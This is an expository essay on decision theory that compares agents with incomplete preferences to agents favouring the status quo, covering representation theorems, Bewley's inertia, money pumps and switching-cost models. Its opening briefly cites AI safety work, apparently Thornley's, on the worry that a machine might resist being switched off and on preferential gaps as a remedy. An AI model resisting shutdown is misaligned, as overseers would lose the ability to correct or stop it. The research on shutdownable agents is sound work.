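# Incomplete preferences and status quo preference: are they the same kind of agent?

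## What does it mean to lack a preference, and what does a default add?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm, a committee or a computer program. Most of the theory assumes that an agent can rank any two options, but an agent with incomplete preferences can't rank some pairs. It neither prefers one option to the other nor regards them as equally good. An agent with a status quo preference can rank every pair, and it gives extra weight to what it already has or to what will happen anyway. Economists and philosophers have studied both kinds of agent for decades. More recently, AI safety researchers have become interested in incomplete preferences, because a machine with no preference about when people switch it off might have no reason to resist them.

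An agent with incomplete preferences and an agent with a status quo preference can be hard to tell apart by their choices. Suppose an agent refuses to trade A for B when it has A, and refuses to trade B for A when it has B. It may be unable to rank A against B, and keep what it has unless it has a reason to switch. Or it may rank them about equally and slightly prefer whichever one it already has. Whether these explanations describe one kind of agent or two depends on what it means to lack a preference, and on how much the refusals come from that lack rather than from a separate habit of keeping what it has.

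### Preference, completeness and utility

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines preference, indifference and preferential gaps by whether an agent ranks one option at least as high as another. If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y but not Y at least as high as X, it prefers X to Y. If it ranks each at least as high as the other, it is indifferent between them. If it ranks neither at least as high as the other, it has a preferential gap. Completeness means that there are no such gaps, so the agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.

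Expected utility theory adds two more conditions, independence and continuity. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change their ranking. Continuity requires, roughly, that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it assigned each outcome a number, its utility, and valued each gamble by multiplying the utilities by their probabilities and adding the results. It values an even chance of an outcome with utility 10 or one with utility 0 at 5, so it prefers a certain outcome with utility 6 to the gamble.

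On these definitions, indifference and a gap look similar because the agent has no preference in either case. Gustafsson points out that someone could relabel all of an expected-utility maximizer's indifferences as gaps without changing anything of practical importance. The usual test for telling the two apart is to improve one option slightly and see whether the agent then prefers it.

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) distinguishes two ways to lack a preference. The first is indifference, where any improvement or worsening of either option creates a preference. For example, you have no preference between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills. If a bill is added to one envelope, you prefer that one, and if a bill is removed, you prefer the other. The second is a preferential gap, where the lack of preference survives some small changes. For example, you may have no preference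 between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown at particular salaries, and another dollar for the accountant probably leaves you just as undecided. Philosophers call the improvement a sweetening and the worsening a souring.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the Small Improvement Argument to a hint by Leonard Savage in 1954 and a version that Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later applied the same reasoning to value, using a choice between life as a lawyer and life as a clarinettist, and Ruth Chang gave the argument its name. Some critics hold that one career is better, or that the two are exactly equal, and that we just don't know which. John Broome and others attribute the difficulty to vagueness. They argue that "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and that in those cases it is neither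 true nor false that the lawyer's life is better. These objections are strongest against claims about what is good. A claim about what an agent will choose is easier to check, which is one reason work on AI tends to define preference by choice.

### Five outcomes

The example from here on is an agent choosing among five jobs. It scores each job for pay and for free time, and prefers one job to another exactly when the first scores higher on both.

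| Job | Pay | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| A- | 2 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 1 |
| A+ | 4 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| B+ | 1 | 5 |

The agent prefers A+ to A, A to A-, and B+ to B. It has no preference in any of the six pairings of an A job with a B job, because the A job always pays more and the B job always gives more free time. Pay is at least 2 in the A jobs and at most 1 in the B jobs, while free time is at most 2 in the A jobs and at least 4 in the B jobs.

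All six are gaps. The agent has no preference between A and B, and improving A to A+ or B to B+ does not create one. A large enough improvement would, however. A job with the pay of A and a free-time score of 5 would beat B on both counts. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, borrows two terms from the philosopher Ralf Bader to draw this distinction. Preferences are locally incomplete when a large enough improvement closes the gap, and globally incomplete when no improvement would. The jobs agent's preferences are locally incomplete. Thornley proposes an AI with globally incomplete preferences, which would have preferences only between possible lives of the same length.

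Analysts build incomplete rankings on purpose. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe a family of decision aids that combine a count of the criteria in an option's favour with a veto. In their simplified version, x ranks at least as high as y if it does at least as well on two criteria out of three and does not trail by 2 or more on any. Compared with (0,0,2), the option (1,1,0) wins on two criteria but trails by 2 on the third, so the veto blocks it. (0,0,2) wins on only one criterion, so neither option ranks at least as high as the other, and no further facts about the options would settle the matter. Cailloux and Destercke contrast this with methods in which the analyst has too little information about somebody's preferences to draw a conclusion. In those cases the gap is in the analyst's knowledge, and the person may well have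 a complete set of preferences.

A single utility number per job can't record the agent's preferences. Suppose it could, so that one job has a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it. The agent has no preference between A and B, so their numbers must be equal. It has no preference between A+ and B, so those numbers must be equal too. Then A and A+ have the same number. But the agent prefers A+ to A, so A+ must have a higher number, which is a contradiction. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) give the same proof using pizza toppings in *Why Not Subagents?*, and it works for any three options where the agent prefers one to another and has no preference between either of them and the third.

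Adding up the two scores does not solve this problem. The totals are 2, 4 and 6 for the A jobs and 4 and 6 for the B jobs, which is consistent with every preference the agent has. But the totals also put A+ above B and B+ above A, so they describe a different agent, one with two preferences that this agent lacks.

The proof rules out only utility functions that assign one number to each job. It still allows a utility function that assigns a number to each job together with a starting point, such as "B, for someone who now has A". A utility function that favours the status quo is of this kind.

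### Acting on a gap

The agent's gap between A and B does not determine which job it will take. Amartya Sen's account of justified choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, permits any option that is not worse than any other available option. It therefore permits both A and B, though it would rule out A- if A were also available. The agent needs some further way to choose between A and B, and there are at least three.

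One rule for choosing without a preference is to keep the default. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley (1986) removed completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty and added what he called an inertia assumption, under which the agent leaves the status quo only for an alternative it prefers. Under this rule, an agent with job A refuses B and B+ but accepts A+. An agent with job B refuses every A job but accepts B+. The two agents have identical preferences but end up with different jobs because they started with different jobs.

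Wentworth and Lorell use the same rule, so their agent moves from its current state to another if and only if it prefers the other. They also remark that an indifferent agent might stay put too, as if it needed a small incentive to trade, and that this makes no practical difference. A refusal to swap is therefore weak evidence of a preferential gap, because an agent that is indifferent but needs a small incentive, or one that prefers A outright, can also refuse.

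An agent that lacks a preference can also choose at random. Thornley lists several things that people might mean by a preference for X over Y, including being disposed to choose X, feeling happier at the prospect of X, representing X as more rewarding, and judging X better. For designing machines, Thornley uses only the first. An agent prefers X if it would reliably choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. The 2025 paper illustrates this with ice cream. On Monday the author picks at random between pistachio and mint. On Tuesday chocolate chips are in stock, and the author picks at random between pistachio and mint choc chip. On Wednesday the pistachio is gone, and the author always picks mint choc chip over plain mint. The jobs agent would behave the same way with B, A and A+, regardless of which job it already had.

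Thornley defines lacking a preference as choosing randomly, whereas Bewley starts with an incomplete ranking and adds inertia to it. Thornley's behavioural definition makes gaps in preference easy to establish, perhaps too easy. Cailloux and Destercke quote Amos Tversky's observation that people who face the same choice repeatedly often choose differently on different occasions, and they concede that this alone may not be a strong enough reason to give up completeness in a model. Even someone who agrees that the preferences are really incomplete could model them as complete and treat the wavering as random fluctuation in how people express them. Under Thornley's definition, the wavering is a lack of preference whatever its cause. The cause hardly matters for predicting whether a machine will resist shutdown, but it matters more for deciding whether two agents are of the same kind.

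The agent could also apply a second criterion, such as going by free time whenever pay and free time disagree. It would then take any B job over any A job, and its choices would show a complete ranking: B+, B, A+, A, A-. The numbers 5 to 1 can represent that ranking. By the behavioural definition, this agent has complete preferences, and the gap remains only in how it arrived at them. Some criteria would make its preferences cyclic. For example, the agent already prefers A+ to A, so a criterion that put A above B and B above A+ would create a cycle.

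Few people defend a fixed tie-breaker of this sort as a general rule for gaps. The closest view in the philosophical literature is probably Chang's. She argues that when the reasons that the facts supply do not decide between two options, a person can commit to one, and the commitment creates a new reason to stick with it if the same choice comes up again. Her view does not carry over directly to every gap, because it concerns options that are "on a par", which she regards as comparable in a fourth way besides better, worse and equal. Where it applies, the agent's earlier choice acts as the second criterion. The agent can pick either option the first time, and from then on it behaves much like one that keeps a default.

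### Default and current state

"Status quo" can mean the current state, which is what the agent has or is in now, or the default, which is what happens if the agent does nothing. In a trading example the two coincide, because the agent keeps what it has until it accepts an offer. They differ when the world changes without the agent's help. Suppose a worker's contract for job A ends on Friday, and her employer will move her to job B unless she files a form. Her current state is A and her default is B. If she has a preferential gap between the jobs, she files the form if her rule is to keep the current state, but lets the move happen if her rule is to keep the default. Similarly, when an operator is about to switch off a running machine, the machine's current state is running and its default is shutdown.

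Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, tested whether people favor the status quo or the default, meaning whatever happens if they do nothing. Earlier experiments had not separated the two, so they wrote scenarios in which change occurs unless somebody acts. Their subjects preferred inaction even when it brought change, and reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that came from acting, whether or not the action preserved the status quo. In a matching task, which required no action, the bias toward the status quo did not appear. Ritov and Baron concluded that this bias comes at least partly from a reluctance to act. To that extent, people who seem attached to what they have are favoring the default.

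Thornley has a more basic objection to building the status quo into the definition of lacking a preference, which is that "some option sets may not have an obvious status quo option." An example is a graduate who has no job and is offered both A and B. One could reply that doing nothing is always the default, which here means staying unemployed. If unemployment scores (-1,-1), the graduate prefers either job to it. Under inertia she then leaves unemployment, but which job she takes is still undetermined.

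Wentworth and Lorell's pizza example has the same structure. Two friends order together and accept a change only if both want it. Their default is cheese. Both prefer either mushroom or anchovy to cheese, but they disagree about which of the two is better. The difficulty doesn't arise in the example because the offers arrive one at a time, and the friends keep whichever of the two toppings they are offered first. If the waiter offered them a choice between mushroom and anchovy, they would need some other way to choose, such as tossing a coin or agreeing on a tie-breaker.

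## What do the representation theorems show once completeness is dropped?

The two friends ordering pizza accept a change only when both want it. Economists have proved that incomplete preferences work like this quite generally. If an agent's preferences meet suitable versions of the other conditions of expected utility theory, there is a set of utility functions such that the agent ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Results like this are called representation theorems because they show that preferences meeting certain conditions can be represented by a formula. None of the formulas below contains a default, which is why Bewley had to add one.

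### Where completeness enters

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the original theorem, that an agent ranks gambles by their expected utility if and only if its preferences meet all four conditions of expected utility theory. The preferences fix the utility function except for its zero point and its unit, which are as arbitrary as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The proof constructs the utility function by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. At p = 1 the agent ranks the gamble at least as high as the outcome, and at p = 0 it ranks the outcome at least as high as the gamble. Completeness guarantees that at least one of these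 rankings holds at every p in between, and continuity guarantees that the range of p over which each ranking holds includes its own endpoint. The two ranges therefore share a value of p, at which the agent is indifferent.

For the jobs agent, they don't meet. Suppose it ranks one gamble at least as high as another exactly when the first averages at least as much pay and at least as much free time. (No two of the five jobs tie on either score, so its preferences among them stay the same.) Suppose also that there is a dream job that scores 5 on both and a dead-end job that scores 0 on both. A gamble that gives the dream job with probability p and the dead-end job otherwise averages 5p on each score. Job A scores 3 for pay and 1 for free time, so the agent prefers the gamble when p is 0.6 or more and prefers A when p is 0.2 or less. Between those values it has a gap, and it is not indifferent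 at any p.

The ends of that range are A's utilities on two scales, 0.2 if only free time counts and 0.6 if only pay counts. The range alone isn't enough to recover the agent's preferences. The range for A+ is 0.4 to 0.8, which overlaps with A's, but the agent prefers A+ because it does better on each scale, so a representation has to include the utility on each scale separately.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) note in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" that completeness was an appropriate or even convenient idealization. The two men had also envisioned a utility with several components, but they did not develop the idea.

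### One function that respects every preference

The first systematic theory without completeness came fifteen years later, in Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). The paper kept transitivity and independence and used a weak form of continuity. Under this condition, if mixing a chance of x into y makes the result better than z no matter how small the chance, then z is not better than y.

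The theory yields a single utility function, and gambles still get their expected utility. Whenever the agent prefers x to y, x has the higher number. But a higher number no longer implies a preference, and many different functions do the job equally well. For the jobs agent, any weighted sum of the two scores works as long as both weights are positive. Here are three of them:

| Utility function | A- | A | A+ | B | B+ |
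|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay + free time | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 × pay + free time | 6 | 10 | 14 | 4 | 8 |
| Pay + 3 × free time | 2 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 16 |

All three functions rank A+ above A, A above A-, and B+ above B. The first ties A and B, the second ranks A higher, and the third ranks B higher. Someone who had only the second function, with A at 10 and B at 4, couldn't tell whether the agent prefers A to B or has no preference between them.

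An agent that always chose by one of these functions would never take a job while preferring another that was available. Like the agent with a fixed tie-breaker, it would choose as if its preferences were complete. But an agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't have to choose this way. Under inertia, an agent with job A refuses B, and an agent with job B refuses A+. A single function could explain both refusals only if it ranked A at least as high as B and B at least as high as A+. None of Aumann's functions can do that, since they all rank A+ above A.

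In a short correction published under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, as pay and free time do here, or if a stronger continuity condition replaces the original one.

### A set of functions that must all agree

Nobody can recover which options an agent leaves unranked from a single utility function, so later theorists turned to sets of functions. In *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) kept transitivity and independence, along with the trivial condition that every gamble ranks at least as high as itself. They also required a stronger form of continuity. If gambles p and q each approach a limit, and the agent ranks p at least as high as q at every step, it must rank p's limit at least as high as q's. The set of possible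 prizes must be a compact metric space, such as any finite list of prizes or all amounts of money from $0 to $100.

Under these conditions there is a set U of utility functions such that the agent ranks gamble p at least as high as gamble q exactly when

*the expected utility of p is at least as great as that of q, for every function u in U.*

This is a multi-utility representation. Unlike with Aumann's function, the agent's preferences can be recovered from it. The agent has a gap between p and q when p ranks higher on one function in the set and q ranks higher on another. For the jobs agent, U can consist of two functions, pay and free time, which rank A and B in opposite orders. If the preferences are complete, one function is enough, and the result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

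Geometry explains why a set of functions appears. Independence implies that the agent's ranking of two gambles depends only on the difference between them. For the jobs agent, each difference is a point on a plane, with the change in pay on one axis and the change in free time on the other. The changes it would accept as no worse fill the upper right quarter of the plane, where neither pay nor free time falls. In general, as McCarthy and colleagues explain using a method from Shapley and Baucells, the acceptable changes form a convex cone, a shape that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. If the cone is closed in the right sense, it is the overlap of half-spaces, each corresponding to one utility function. The quarter-plane is the overlap of two half-planes, one where pay doesn't fall and one where free time doesn't fall. Completeness would require the agent to accept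 either a change or its reverse, whatever the change. A quarter-plane is too small for that, but a half-plane is large enough and needs only one function.

The set is unique only in a limited sense. Multiplying a function by a positive number or adding a constant to it makes no difference, just as in the original theorem. Adding the function "pay plus free time" to the set makes no difference either, because the sum can't fall unless one of its parts does. *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) shows that, for gambles over a finite or countable set of outcomes, two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they become equal after each is expanded in two steps. The first step adds all constants and all positive multiples of the set's functions, and the second adds every average and every limit of these.

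Replacing free time with the sum, however, closes the gap. On the set of pay and "pay plus free time", A scores 3 and 4 while B scores 0 and 4, so an agent with that set would prefer A to B.

We can think of the functions as members of a committee. Leonetti reads the representation as unanimity among several complete preferences, and gives the example of a car buyer who cares about price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. But the number of functions need not match the number of parts inside the agent. If one member cares about pay and another about free time, adding a third who cares about the total does not change the committee's joint ranking.

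For gambles that each have finitely many possible results, Leonetti proves that a natural continuity condition guarantees a representation if the full set of outcomes can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not always if there are too many to number. McCarthy and colleagues found a similar limit for a weaker condition. Neither result contradicts the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, which assumes a stronger form of continuity, or affects a choice among a few jobs. Theorists still use the version for finitely many dimensions. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026), for example, uses it to represent incomplete preferences in a quantum setting.

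### Uncertain probabilities

All of these gambles have known odds, but often nobody knows the odds. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called the first case risk and the second uncertainty. Bewley set out to make this distinction rigorous, using a framework due to Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann. In it, an act assigns a gamble with known odds to each way the world might turn out. Drilling for oil, for instance, is an act that gives a firm one gamble if there is oil and another if there isn't.

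*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) points out that Bewley kept all the standard conditions except completeness. The resulting agent has one utility function and a set of probability distributions. It ranks act f at least as high as act g exactly when f has at least as much expected utility as g under every distribution in the set. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) states this as a worst-case test, in which the ranking holds if the smallest value of f's expected utility minus g's, across all the distributions, is zero or more.

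A ticket pays $1 if there is oil. The agent's probabilities for oil run from 0.3 to 0.6, and its utility is proportional to money. It can buy a ticket, sell one (promising to pay the $1), or do nothing.

| Price | Expected gain from buying | Expected gain from selling | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | +$0.05 to +$0.35 | -$0.35 to -$0.05 | Buy |
| $0.45 | -$0.15 to +$0.15 | -$0.15 to +$0.15 | None |
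| $0.65 | -$0.35 to -$0.05 | +$0.05 to +$0.35 | Sell |

The agent prefers buying to doing nothing at any price below 30 cents, and prefers selling to doing nothing at any price above 60 cents. Between those prices it has a preference gap. If a seller cuts the price from 45 cents to 44, the agent is still undecided. An agent with a single probability of 0.45 would buy below 45 cents, sell above it, and be indifferent only at exactly 45 cents.

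As with the jobs, the range of values for each option does not determine how the agent ranks the options. If a second ticket pays $1 when there is no oil, its probability of paying runs from 0.4 to 0.7, so the agent buys it below 40 cents. The agent would pay any price below $1 for the two tickets together, because the pair is certain to pay $1, even though its limits for the separate tickets add up to only 70 cents. Each of those limits is based on the probability of oil that is worst for that ticket, and no single probability is worst for both.

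The agent could keep completeness by treating the middle range as indifference. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* describes a rule of this kind from Lehrer and Teper, under which the agent ranks f at least as high as g when at least one distribution supports that ranking. The resulting ranking is complete but not transitive. For example, the agent is indifferent between the oil ticket and 45 cents in cash, and between 45 cents and an improved ticket that pays $1.01, yet it prefers the improved ticket to the original under every probability it has. Relabelling gaps as indifferences therefore breaks the theory, although the reverse is harmless.

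### What inertia adds

At 45 cents, the ranking doesn't determine whether the agent buys, sells or does nothing. Bewley settles this by adding inertia as a separate assumption. The central problem of the paper's journal version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), is to make inertia precise and defend its rationality. That work would be unnecessary if inertia followed from dropping completeness.

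With inertia, an agent that has no ticket neither buys nor sells at 45 cents. An agent that already owns one keeps it at 45 cents and sells it only above 60 cents. The two agents, like the two job holders, differ only in their starting points.

Other rules fit the same ranking. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) presents inertia as one approach to incompleteness, and also discusses a "cautious" way to complete a Bewley ranking, which values each act by its lowest expected utility. At 45 cents, a cautious agent without a ticket also does nothing, because buying and selling could each have an expected loss of 15 cents. But if it already has a ticket, it values the ticket at 30 cents and sells it for 45, while the inertial agent would keep it.

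Hill describes another strategy, in which the agent acts on hunches, or beliefs in which it has little confidence, like an entrepreneur who backs a venture on a gut feeling. If its hunch is that the probability of oil is 0.5, this agent buys at 45 cents. Three agents with the same incomplete ranking therefore respond to the same offers in three different ways, and only the inertial one consults a default. Incomplete preferences allow an agent to rely on a default but do not require it to.

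Inertia doesn't settle every choice that incompleteness leaves open, as with the graduate who has two job offers. Suppose the agent can have the oil ticket for 25 cents or the no-oil ticket for 35 cents, but not both. It prefers either one to doing nothing, but it doesn't rank the two tickets against each other. *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva 2008) makes the general point that incomplete preferences can't settle a choice among several improvements. The paper derives a set of probabilities from status quo bias, whereas Bewley assumes incompleteness.

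### Gaps in beliefs and gaps in tastes

The jobs agent knows exactly what each job offers but still can't rank A against B. The ticket agent can rank sums of money but lacks a definite probability. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call the first problem indecisiveness in tastes and the second indecisiveness in beliefs. They represent indecisiveness in tastes with one probability distribution and many utility functions, and indecisiveness in beliefs with one utility function and many distributions.

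Ok and colleagues show that, given independence and continuity, a partial form of completeness holds exactly when an agent's preferences fit either Bewley's model or the model with many utilities and one distribution. An agent can also be undecided about both probabilities and values, like a manager who is unsure whether a project will succeed and can't weigh its profit against the jobs that would be lost. *Objective and Subjective Expected Utility with Incomplete Preferences* gives a representation for such agents that includes both models as special cases.

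The two kinds of gap close in different ways. If a survey fixed the probability of oil at 0.5, the ticket agent would buy below 50 cents and sell above it, so its gap would disappear. No survey would help the jobs agent choose between A and B. That agent would have to change what it wants or be offered something better on both counts. Under inertia, both agents turn down the trade, so an observer can't tell from one refusal which kind of gap caused it.

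Gaps in beliefs may also depend on how much is at stake, which the standard model doesn't allow. Hill imagines an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone has seen fifteen draws with replacement, nine of them black. One bet wins $15 if the next ball is black and loses $10 if it is white. Another wins $1.5 million or loses $1 million. Both are favourable if the probability of black is above 0.4, so an agent with a fixed set of probabilities, and utility proportional to money, has to treat them alike. But a sensible person might take the small bet and be unable to decide about the large one.

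Hill's explanation is that people need more confidence in a belief to act on it when more is at stake. In Hill's model, the agent lacks a determinate preference exactly when its confidence in the relevant beliefs falls short of what the stakes require. To allow this, the model weakens independence so that it applies only where the agent has a determinate preference. But independence gives the convex cones their shape, so anyone convinced by the urn example has to give up part of the neat theory along with completeness.

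### Is completeness a requirement of rationality?

Aumann admitted that all the conditions of expected utility theory describe people inaccurately, and singled out completeness as "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Some choices concern situations that a person will never face, and others are too complicated for a confident judgment. Someone might also prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the lottery when the chances are reversed, but be unwilling to name the exact odds at which the preference flips. Aumann doubted that a rational person must have an answer in such cases.

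Hill finds two kinds of argument for incomplete preferences in the later literature. One is psychological realism, which Hill traces to Aumann and to Dubra and colleagues, among others. The other is normative and appears in Aumann and Bewley. Further examples are committees that act only on unanimous judgments, and so often have no view, and people who hold themselves to preferences they could prove correct to others. The argument from realism has some experimental support. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl designed choices in which certain patterns fit Bewley's model but no model that assumes completeness, and they report evidence that people do have incomplete preferences.

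Some readers of Aumann have objected in online discussions that this gives a better theory of people and businesses, but not of ideal reasoners. The objection has force against some of the examples, because an agent with unlimited time could work through the complicated and hypothetical choices, and might well find its exact odds for cocoa. It has less force against the urn, because fifteen draws don't fix the proportion of black balls, however well the agent reasons. An ideal agent could start from a single prior distribution and arrive at a single probability, but the objectors would still have to explain why it must. The objection has even less force against the jobs example, because that agent has nothing left to work out.

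The representation theorems show that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity. Those conditions therefore can't be used to argue that a rational agent must have complete preferences. That claim needs a separate argument, and the usual one is that an agent with incomplete preferences is vulnerable to a money pump.

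## Can a utility function that favours the status quo produce the same choices?

People use money-pump arguments to show that an agent like the jobs agent ought to complete its preferences. One reply is that the agent has nothing to complete. If it keeps its job unless it prefers another, it may already choose like an agent that can rank every pair of jobs and gives its current job some extra utility. This reply holds only for some kinds of extra utility.

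There are twenty moves from one of the five jobs to another. Under inertia, the jobs agent makes four of them (A- to A, A- to A+, A to A+, and B to B+) and refuses the other sixteen. It keeps its current job if it does nothing, so the default and the current state are the same. The table compares this agent with five kinds of utility maximizer, where d is the agent's current job and x is the job on offer.

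| What counts besides the utility of each job | The agent leaves d for x when | Matches the jobs agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and d never changes | u(x) > u(d) | Yes, for that d |
| One bonus for any status quo | u(x) > u(d) + c | No |
| A bonus that depends on d | u(x) > u(d) + c(d) | No |
| A cost that depends on d and x | u(x) - k(d, x) > u(d) | Yes |
| A separate utility function for each d | u(x, d) > u(d, d) | Yes, but so does any other agent |

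### One bonus for every job

If the agent always has job A when an offer arrives, an ordinary utility function explains its decisions without any bonus. One such function is three times pay plus free time, which gives A- 6, A 10, A+ 14, B 4 and B+ 8. Only A+ scores higher than A, so an agent that maximizes this function leaves A only for A+, just as the jobs agent does. If the status quo never changes, we can always construct a function that fits by assigning 0 to the status quo, 1 to every job the agent would leave it for, and -1 to every other job.

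The function that worked for A fails when the agent starts with B. B has the lowest score of the five, so a maximizer with job B would take any other job, while the jobs agent would take only B+.

The simplest repair is to add a constant bonus c to the utility of the status quo d, so that the agent leaves d for another option x only if u(x) is greater than u(d) + c. *Games with switching costs and endogenous references* (Guney and Richter, 2022) gives an example with three options worth 0, 2 and 4 and a switching cost of 3. The agent moves from the option worth 0 to the one worth 4, because the gain of 4 exceeds the cost. It doesn't move from 0 to 2 or from 2 to 4, because each gain is only 2.

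Such an agent can seem to have preferential gaps even though its utility function ranks everything. It won't swap the option worth 2 for the one worth 4, or the other way round, and it still won't if someone raises the 4 to 4.5. Anyone who tests for gaps by making small improvements and watching for refusals would conclude that the agent has one.

Mathematicians call a ranking with a fixed threshold a semiorder, a concept from *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956). Utility theorists had generally assumed that if someone has no preference between x and y and none between y and z, they have none between x and z. Luce dropped this assumption because people can't detect every difference in utility. Someone who likes sweet tea may not taste the difference between 2 spoons of sugar and 2.25, or between 2.25 and 2.5, but may taste the difference between 2 and 2.5 and prefer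 the sweeter cup.

A constant bonus can't reproduce the jobs agent's decisions about A-, A, A+ and B:

- The agent leaves A- for A, so u(A) > u(A-) + c.
- It leaves A for A+, so u(A+) > u(A) + c.
- It refuses to leave A- for B, so u(B) ≤ u(A-) + c.
- It refuses to leave B for A+, so u(A+) ≤ u(B) + c.

The moves the agent accepts imply that the utility of A+ exceeds that of A- by more than 2c, but the moves it refuses imply that the difference is at most 2c, which is a contradiction.

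The bonus must be small enough for the agent to accept a slightly better job of the same type, yet large enough to stop it from changing type. Suppose the bonus is 1 and the A jobs have utilities of 0, 1.5 and 3. Then B must be worth at most 1, or the agent would leave A- for B. But B must also be worth at least 2, or the agent would leave it for A+, so no utility for B meets both conditions.

### A different bonus for each job

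A worker may be more attached to some jobs than to others, so the bonus could depend on which job the agent has. This solves the problem with A-, A, A+ and B. The following numbers work:

| Job | Utility | Bonus if the agent has it | An offer must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A- | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A+ | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |

An agent with these utilities and bonuses moves up through the A jobs. It never leaves an A job for B, because B is worth only 1, and it never leaves B for an A job, because none is worth more than 4.

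B+ breaks the scheme. The agent leaves B for B+, so B+ must be worth more than 4. But the agent would then also leave A for it, since any offer worth more than 3 is enough to make it leave A. Other numbers don't help, because four of the jobs agent's decisions already contradict each other:

*u(B+) ≤ u(A) + c(A) < u(A+) ≤ u(B) + c(B) < u(B+)*

The agent refuses to leave A for B+, leaves A for A+, refuses to leave B for A+, and leaves B for B+. If each option had a single fixed utility, B+ would be worth no more than A, A less than A+, A+ no more than B, and B less than B+, so B+ would be worth less than itself.

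If each job x has a bonus c(x), we can picture the job as an interval on a line from u(x) to u(x) + c(x). The agent leaves d for x when x's interval lies entirely above d's. Peter Fishburn studied such rankings, called interval orders, in the early 1970s.

A utility function that favours the status quo can produce the same choices as some incomplete preferences. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that gives up the status quo only if the worst case for the alternative is better than the best case for the status quo. If the agent's probabilities of oil run from 0.3 to 0.6, the ticket that pays $1 if there is oil has an expected value between 30 and 60 cents. Suppose we give the ticket a utility of 30, plus a bonus of 30 when the agent already holds it, and give cash its face value in cents and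 no bonus. An agent with these utilities buys the ticket only below 30 cents and sells it only above 60. Bewley's agent, which has incomplete preferences and inertia, makes the same choices when trading this ticket for cash.

The two agents choose differently when offered an identical ticket plus a penny in exchange for the ticket they hold. Bewley's agent accepts because the new package is a penny better under every probability. The agent that Echenique and colleagues describe refuses because the new package could be worth as little as 31 cents and the old ticket as much as 60. The ticket, the ticket plus a penny, 45 cents and 46 cents form the same pattern as A, A+, B and B+, so no bonus that depends only on the status quo can reproduce the choices of Bewley's agent here.

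Echenique and colleagues interpret the refusal as a failure of reasoning. Their agent knows the range of values for each option but can't compare two options under the same theory of the world. They prove that such an agent always prefers an option that is better in every state of the world only if it maximizes expected utility with a single probability distribution. In their model, an agent whose preference gaps come from uncertain probabilities must therefore sometimes turn down a sure improvement. A sensible agent would take the penny, so their agent is a poor substitute for Bewley's.

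Any agent with a utility function and a status quo bonus of zero or more, whether constant or different for each job, can also be described as having inertia and transitive preferences, which are usually incomplete. If it would leave z for y and y for x, it would also leave z for x, because each move raises its utility by more than the bonus. We can therefore say that it prefers x to d whenever it would leave d for x. The jobs agent, however, has incomplete preferences that cannot be described using such a bonus.

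### A cost for each move

So far, the bonus has not depended on which job is on offer. Guney and Richter (2018), in *Costly switching from a status quo*, let the cost of a switch depend on both the status quo and the alternative. The agent chooses the option with the highest utility after subtracting the cost of switching to it.

This is enough to match all twenty of the jobs agent's decisions. Let the utility of a job be pay plus free time, so A- has a utility of 2, A and B have 4, and A+ and B+ have 6. Changing job type subtracts 4, and moving between jobs of the same type subtracts nothing. The biggest gain in job utility from changing type is also 4, from A- to B+, so changing type never leaves the agent better off. Within a type, the agent takes any better job.

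However, a flat penalty for changing type gives the wrong choice for some other jobs. A job that scores 3 for pay and 5 for free time beats B on both counts, so the jobs agent would leave B for it. But if the new job counts as an A job, its total of 8 exceeds B's 4 by exactly the penalty, and the maximizer stays put. A prohibitive penalty for changing type always works only if preferences are globally incomplete, meaning that no improvement could ever lead the agent to change type.

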